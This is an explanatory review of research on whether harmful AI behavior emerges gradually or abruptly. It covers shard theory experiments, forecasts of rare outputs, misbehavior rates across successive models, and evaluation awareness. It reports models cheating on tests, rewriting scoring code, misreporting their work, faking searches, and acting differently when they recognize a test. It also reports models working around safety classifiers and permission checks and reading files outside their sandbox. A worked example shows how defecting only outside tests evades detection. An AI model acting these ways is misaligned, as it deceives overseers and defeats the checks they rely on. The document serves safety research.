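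Without those positions, the share of runs that learned to go straight to the cheese fell from 91% to 67%. Removing the corresponding positions at the opposite corner had little effect, lowering the share only to 89%. The researchers had singled out these positions because the network already treated them differently while it was still ignoring the cheese. One simple interpretation is that learning from these positions first helped the network learn to go to the cheese later. The agent may have changed its behavior when it discovered a better policy, long after that policy would first have earned it more reward, as in some of the phase transitions in reward hacking.

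### Several rules inside one network

If the heuristics argument is right, the network should contain separate rules. Elliott and colleagues looked for them by estimating how the complexity of each part of the network would change if a given starting position became slightly more common in training. When the agent first learned to go straight to the cheese, the starting positions formed two clusters, those from which heading for the corner had already led to the cheese and those from which it hadn't. They suggest that the network kept a simple routine for the first cluster and added a more complex one for the second. The agent's behavior was close to optimal in both, so watching it wouldn't have revealed the difference.

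They tested this by pushing the network's internal activity toward the pattern it would have if the cheese were on the opposite side of the mouse, and recording how large a push it took to change the agent's preferred move. In agents trained with the cheese always in a random cell, the first method singled out one or two directions in 79% of runs, and these directions usually took a larger push. The directions varied from run to run. This supports the idea that the network handles different situations with different routines, even where nothing in the task calls for it.

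The evidence about where the routines come from is less consistent. Agents that had skipped the corner-seeking policy showed more special treatment of some directions than agents that had passed through it, with a difference in resistance about 1.7 times as large. They should have shown less if the special treatment were left over from that policy.

The two clusters later moved closer together and the responses shrank about sevenfold, but the agent's behavior hardly changed. A network can therefore reorganize its rules without visibly changing what the agent does, so constant behavior is weak evidence that the rules have stayed the same.

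### Goals left over from earlier training

The cheese agent had a single task. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies what happens to an agent's rules when its task changes. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal, and another 96 learned one goal followed by a second. They then had all 108 agents choose between objects in 276 different pairs, including colors and shapes that no agent had seen in training. They ran each pair 100 times and counted which object the agent reached first.

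The agents' preferences were graded. Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the softmax formula to turn differences in score into probabilities. For about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. An agent trained to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, so the second round of training had added to its goals without erasing the earlier ones.

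To predict such preferences, Brown and Young model an agent with only ten numbers. In the simplest version, each color and shape has its own value, and an object's score is the sum of the two. Training on a goal raises the values of its color and shape until the goal reaches a target score, then stops. Suppose the target is 2, all values start at zero, and colors and shapes are equally easy to learn:

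| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, a red cross already has a score of 1 because it is red. Training only has to add another 1, which it splits between "red" and "cross". The agent ends up valuing crosses half as much as if it had trained on red crosses alone. Offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, it would choose the diamond 62% of the time, although its most recent goal was a cross. Brown and Young observed this pattern in their agents. Their full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, because shape usually influenced the agents more than color did.

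This model describes gradual change, and it predicted preferences better than a version that considered only the last stage of training. But Brown and Young measured preferences only after training, so their results can't show whether a preference grew slowly or appeared suddenly. The graded choices also may not reflect randomness. Each test used many different mazes, and an agent that always went to the nearer of two acceptable objects would also split its choices between them. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so the study can't show how much the outcome depends on chance.

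Their results support one part of the heuristics argument, that training on a new goal can leave earlier rules in place. They also cite Mini and colleagues (2023), who found circuits that drive goal-seeking in a maze-solving agent. Neither finding implies that rules are always replaced one at a time. The cheese agent had been failing in 42% of episodes, and those failures ended in a single transition because all of those episodes required the same new ability to follow the cheese in any direction.

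### From a gridworld to a large model

A large language model differs from the cheese agent in ways that could make its behavior change more gradually. It has already learned many rules from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it has less to discover. It also trains on many tasks, and if its behavior changes abruptly at different times on different tasks, the average could change smoothly.

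A rule that works across many tasks could have the opposite effect. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* raises the possibility that acquiring resources or control is such a rule. A network might be able to represent this rule more simply than a separate policy for each environment, so training could favor it even if it earned somewhat less reward. By the free-energy formula, after a million episodes the idealized learner would still prefer a policy whose complexity was lower by 100 if it lost less than 0.0014 in reward per episode. If the simpler policy lost nothing, the learner would never abandon it. Nobody has shown that this happens in large models. The thousandfold error in timing for the cheese agent is also a reason not to take these numbers literally.

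The heuristics argument would weaken further if a model learned to plan explicitly, by working out the consequences of its options before choosing one. Such a model would compute something like the payoff gap each time it acted. Given evidence that the payoffs had changed, it could change its behavior immediately, without further training.

Supporters and critics of shard theory disagree about how likely this is. A reader commenting on *Shard theory is it true for humans* accepts the theory for very basic reinforcement learning systems but suggests that larger ones might develop higher-level goals, or that developers might add them on purpose. The forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* goes further, arguing that Turner's view that trained agents generally don't aim for reward fails even for policy gradient methods. The reason given is *meta-learning*, in which a network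 acquires its own learning procedure during training. Such a network could adjust to new rewards without changing its parameters, which the third step of the heuristics argument rules out.

The reward-seeking in o3 fits the argument poorly, because the late checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed about the grader. A model could also plan in some situations and follow habits in others, which would make its behavior steady in familiar tasks but sensitive to payoffs when it plans.

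The cheese agent showed a small version of this change. Early in training, moving the cheese did not affect the mouse's direction. By the end, moving the cheese from the mouse's left to its right immediately reversed the mouse's direction. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model at each of several checkpoints, changing only the payoffs described in the prompt. If the model's choices began to follow those payoffs partway through training, its earlier steadiness would no longer predict how it would respond to a new incentive.

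## Forecasting rare harmful outputs from their small probabilities

A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so a harmful behavior should appear rarely before it appears often. This smoothness is useful because developers could find the first cases and fix the model before the behavior becomes common. The expected number of cases is the number of uses times the probability per use. At a probability of one in 100,000, a million uses yield about ten cases on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. But a test with 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of finding none.

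A test without failures rules out only fairly common behavior. After *N* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*N*, so after 1,000 such trials the rate could still be about one failure in 333 uses. *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that sampling enough transcripts to find a behavior becomes impractical as the behavior gets rarer.

### Extrapolating from hundreds of queries to thousands

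*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a reply to that query shows a given behavior. This gets more information out of a small test than recording only whether each reply shows the behavior, because it can distinguish between queries that have so far produced only safe replies. One such query might have an elicitation probability of one in a million and another one in a thousand. For a specific harmful sentence, the researchers can calculate this probability directly from the model's word probabilities. For a broader behavior, they have to sample many replies to each query.

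Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the forecast is of the highest probability expected among *n* queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). They assume that the scores have a *Gumbel tail*, one of the three tail shapes allowed by extreme value theory. Under this assumption, the highest score rises linearly with log *n*. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger *n*.

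In other words, each tenfold increase in queries divides −log *p* by the same number. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is about one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The forecast then continues as follows:

| Queries | −log *p* (natural logarithm) | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
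| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested two kinds of behavior in Claude models. One was giving information about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The other was choosing misaligned actions, such as gaining power, avoiding shutdown or moving the model's weights elsewhere, in two-option questions. For the second, they generated 100,000 system prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities, and looked for the prompts most likely to produce the misaligned choice.

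The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict risk across up to three orders of magnitude more. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all the combinations of sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the ones outside the factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

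For misaligned actions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on the questions where developers would most need a forecast, namely those where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

In all of these forecasts, only the number of queries grows, while the model and the kind of query stay the same. The method therefore does not cover a more capable successor or users who adapt their queries to the model's weaknesses.

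The method also depends on the same randomness that is claimed to smooth out abrupt shifts in behavior. If a model answered every query deterministically, each elicitation probability would be 0 or 1, and a test set of all zeros would contain no trend to extrapolate. Reasoning models lose much of their randomness during training, so these forecasts may get harder to make.

When a model's outputs aren't random, rare ones can still be forecast if their severity can be measured by degree. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) studied models that always chose the most likely next word, and estimated how often random prompts made them produce extremely long or repetitive output. The method keeps the prompts with the longest outputs, generates variations on them, and repeats this with a higher threshold each time. This splits a one-in-a-million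 event into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, which a modest sample can estimate. As few as 200 replies were enough for an estimate. But the random prompts don't resemble what users write, so the estimates are useful for comparing models and don't predict rates in deployment. The method also needs a behavior that comes in degrees, and an agent that disables its off switch may not do anything milder of the same kind first.

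### Measurements that hide a steady rise

Forecasting a successor's behavior requires a quantity that changes gradually from one model to the next. Success at a long task often doesn't. If an agent has to get 50 steps right in a row, its success rate is the rate per step raised to the 50th power:

| Success per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
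| 99.9% | 95% |

Suppose an agent attempts a task of about 50 steps 100 times, and we record only complete successes. We will probably see none if the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and about 60 if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Recording where each attempt fails would reveal the improvement much earlier. If the task had no step limit, the agent would complete an average of nine steps before its first mistake at 90% accuracy per step, and 19 at 95%.

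This effect was central to a dispute about *emergent abilities*, which seem to be absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many such jumps came from how researchers scored answers. For example, a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size.

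In 2022, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda had applied a similar idea to the sharp left turn. On seven tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, accuracy turned sharply upward at a certain model size, but the log-probability of the right answer rose smoothly with size. Perez and Nanda proposed tracking the log-probability of behaviors such as power-seeking in models that don't yet show them. They later clarified that they hoped to predict whether a dangerous behavior would emerge, rather than when.

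Critics replied that a smooth curve doesn't show where accuracy will jump, and that the curves might be just as smooth for tasks on which accuracy stayed flat. They also pointed out that a network's internal organization sometimes changes abruptly while its overall performance barely changes. Defenders thought the number of steps in a task and the spread of the model's scores were enough to calculate where accuracy would jump, but agreed that someone would have to test this.

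Another objection was that a rising log-probability may only mean that a model is becoming more coherent. Suppose the probability of a coherent harmful plan rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, while that of a coherent harmless plan rises from 1% to 10%. Both plans have become ten times as likely, so the odds between them haven't changed. Jason Wei and colleagues published data in 2022 that showed a similar pattern. The log-probabilities of right and wrong answers both rose slowly with training compute, and separated only at a little over 10²² operations. Log-odds between competing behaviors are therefore a better warning than the log-probability of one of them.

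In 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict largely because one must also predict the probabilities of the wrong answers. The same year, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's training loss falls below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. So scoring explains some jumps but not all of them. For a behavior such as concealing an ability, it is also unclear which text's probability to track.

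### Misbehavior in successive models

The most detailed public record of misbehavior across models comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive reasoning models, from August 2025 to March 2026. An automated grader looked for disallowed content in the model's replies and found these rates per 100,000 replies:

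| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
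| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Six of the nine rates ended higher than they started and three ended lower, often after changing direction. The rate of extremism rose about 18-fold from one model to the next, but it started at only about one reply in a million. No other rate changed by more than a factor of four between consecutive models, and all nine behaviors remained rare. These changes had causes besides the models themselves. OpenAI also updated its system prompts, and the typical rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next.

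In one new behavior, which Williams and colleagues call *calculator hacking*, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This looks more like discovering an option than gradually shifting between known ones.

Williams and colleagues also tried to predict each model's rates before release. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Where a rate later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content it was right 92% of the time, while predictions from a standard set of difficult prompts were right only 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its largest miss was on calculator hacking, where it predicted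 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute this mainly to mismatches between the simulation and real deployment. They suspect these arose mainly because the simulation used a different sampling pipeline from the one that serves users.

Unlike Perez and Nanda's proposal, this method requires a finished model to test, so developers can use it to learn what the new model does but not what the one after it will do. Like other tests that rely on sampling, it can also miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

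At Anthropic, some rates fell as abilities rose. Anthropic (2026) describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, a summary of the same *system card* (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), gives rates of cheating for the two models:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45% | 37.5% |
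| The same, with a prompt against cheating | 37.5% | 20% |
| Using a graphical interface, with a prompt against cheating | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Alignment both rose and fell in later models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 but was less aligned than the company's more capable recent models. Anthropic then described Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far, based on an automated audit of its behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports slightly more misaligned behavior than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, refused malicious requests in agent tests at the lowest rate of the models compared, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

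Outside evaluators report worse results, though with fewer comparable numbers. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models didn't reliably report it when asked. NIST, the US standards agency, cites similar observations by METR, an independent evaluator, which saw models rewrite tests or scoring code to get higher scores. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (2025) argues that more sophisticated models seem to cheat more, and cites a study by Zhong and colleagues in which GPT-5 had the highest rate of cheating on code.

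The published rates rose for some behaviors and fell for others, mostly by factors of less than four. None shows a rare behavior becoming usual from one model to the next. This is weak evidence for smoothing, because successive models differ in more than capability. Developers train against the misbehavior they find, so better safety training could hide a payoff gap that was moving toward misbehavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment.

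### Models that recognize a test

The main objection to using tests for early warning is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently in deployment. Its behavior would then change abruptly between test and deployment inputs, even if its output probabilities on any given input changed smoothly with capability.

Suppose an agent gains 5 by defecting in real use and loses 5 by defecting in a test. If it gives probability *b* to being in a test, its expected gain from defecting is 5 − 10*b*. At temperature 1, it defects in 0.7% of cases when *b* is 99% and in 98.9% when *b* is 5%. The defection rate changes smoothly with *b*, but if tests all produce a high *b* and real use a low one, developers would see only the two ends of the curve. At temperature 0.5, the rate in tests falls to about one in 18,000, and most test sets would miss the behavior.

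Current models can readily distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The difference appears explicitly in models' reasoning less often than they can detect it. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 1% to 27% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with only 0.018% of real conversations.

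Filtering out training examples in which a model reasons that it might be in a test may not prevent such reasoning. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment that used this filtering. Such reasoning still increased during a short run of reinforcement learning, and Hobbhahn expects this to happen by default in models trained that way.

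Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and until recently it often seemed not to. An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that this has changed. The experiment gave models an obvious chance to cheat, and one version of the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior.

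| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence | Factor by which the odds fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 6.8 |

Two successive models therefore responded very differently to the same sentence. This result is tentative because it comes from one environment and a sentence chosen for having been the most revealing in earlier work. On a wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. But peralice also found Fable 5.2 misreporting what its solutions did, and the model exploited a flaw in an ordinary coding task that wasn't designed to catch cheating. One suggestion in the debate over Perez and Nanda's proposal was to treat a sudden fall in a harmful behavior that had been rising with model size as a warning sign. A sharp drop in cheating on recognizable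 tests may also be a warning sign.

Anthropic's measurements of the same generation changed more gradually. The company looks for signs inside the model that it is treating a situation as a test and letting this influence a choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that strong signs appeared in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. cheema objects that the company didn't say how much this recognition changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit's scores for the effect.

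There is some disagreement about why models cheat. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that Claude Opus follows an overpowering urge to appear successful, even when it can see that its user dislikes the result. If so, it should behave much the same whether or not anyone is grading it, and tests would be a good guide to deployment. In a reply, one of the researchers behind the o3 experiment cites that experiment as evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, in which case tests could be a poor guide.

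One remedy is to make tests resemble real use. In Williams and colleagues' simulated deployments, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. When the researchers gave the simulator the original code, past tool results and read-only access to services, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without these resources, it did so 11.6% of the time. A more capable model might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. Realistic conversations also don't help with opportunities that no earlier model had, because old conversations don't include them.

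Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a model that deliberately misbehaves only rarely. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 can intentionally take an action very rarely. A model that could keep its rate of misbehavior at one in a million would have a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000 tests without having to recognize any of them as tests.

Developers can also monitor models during deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries to estimate how much longer a deployment can safely continue. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, or starting other agents without such checks, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That rate could still give developers up to 100 cases to study per million completions.

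Such cases provide a warning only if someone notices them. While testing Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's external partners caught it reading files outside its test environment. The partner investigated and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had already used the same exploit.
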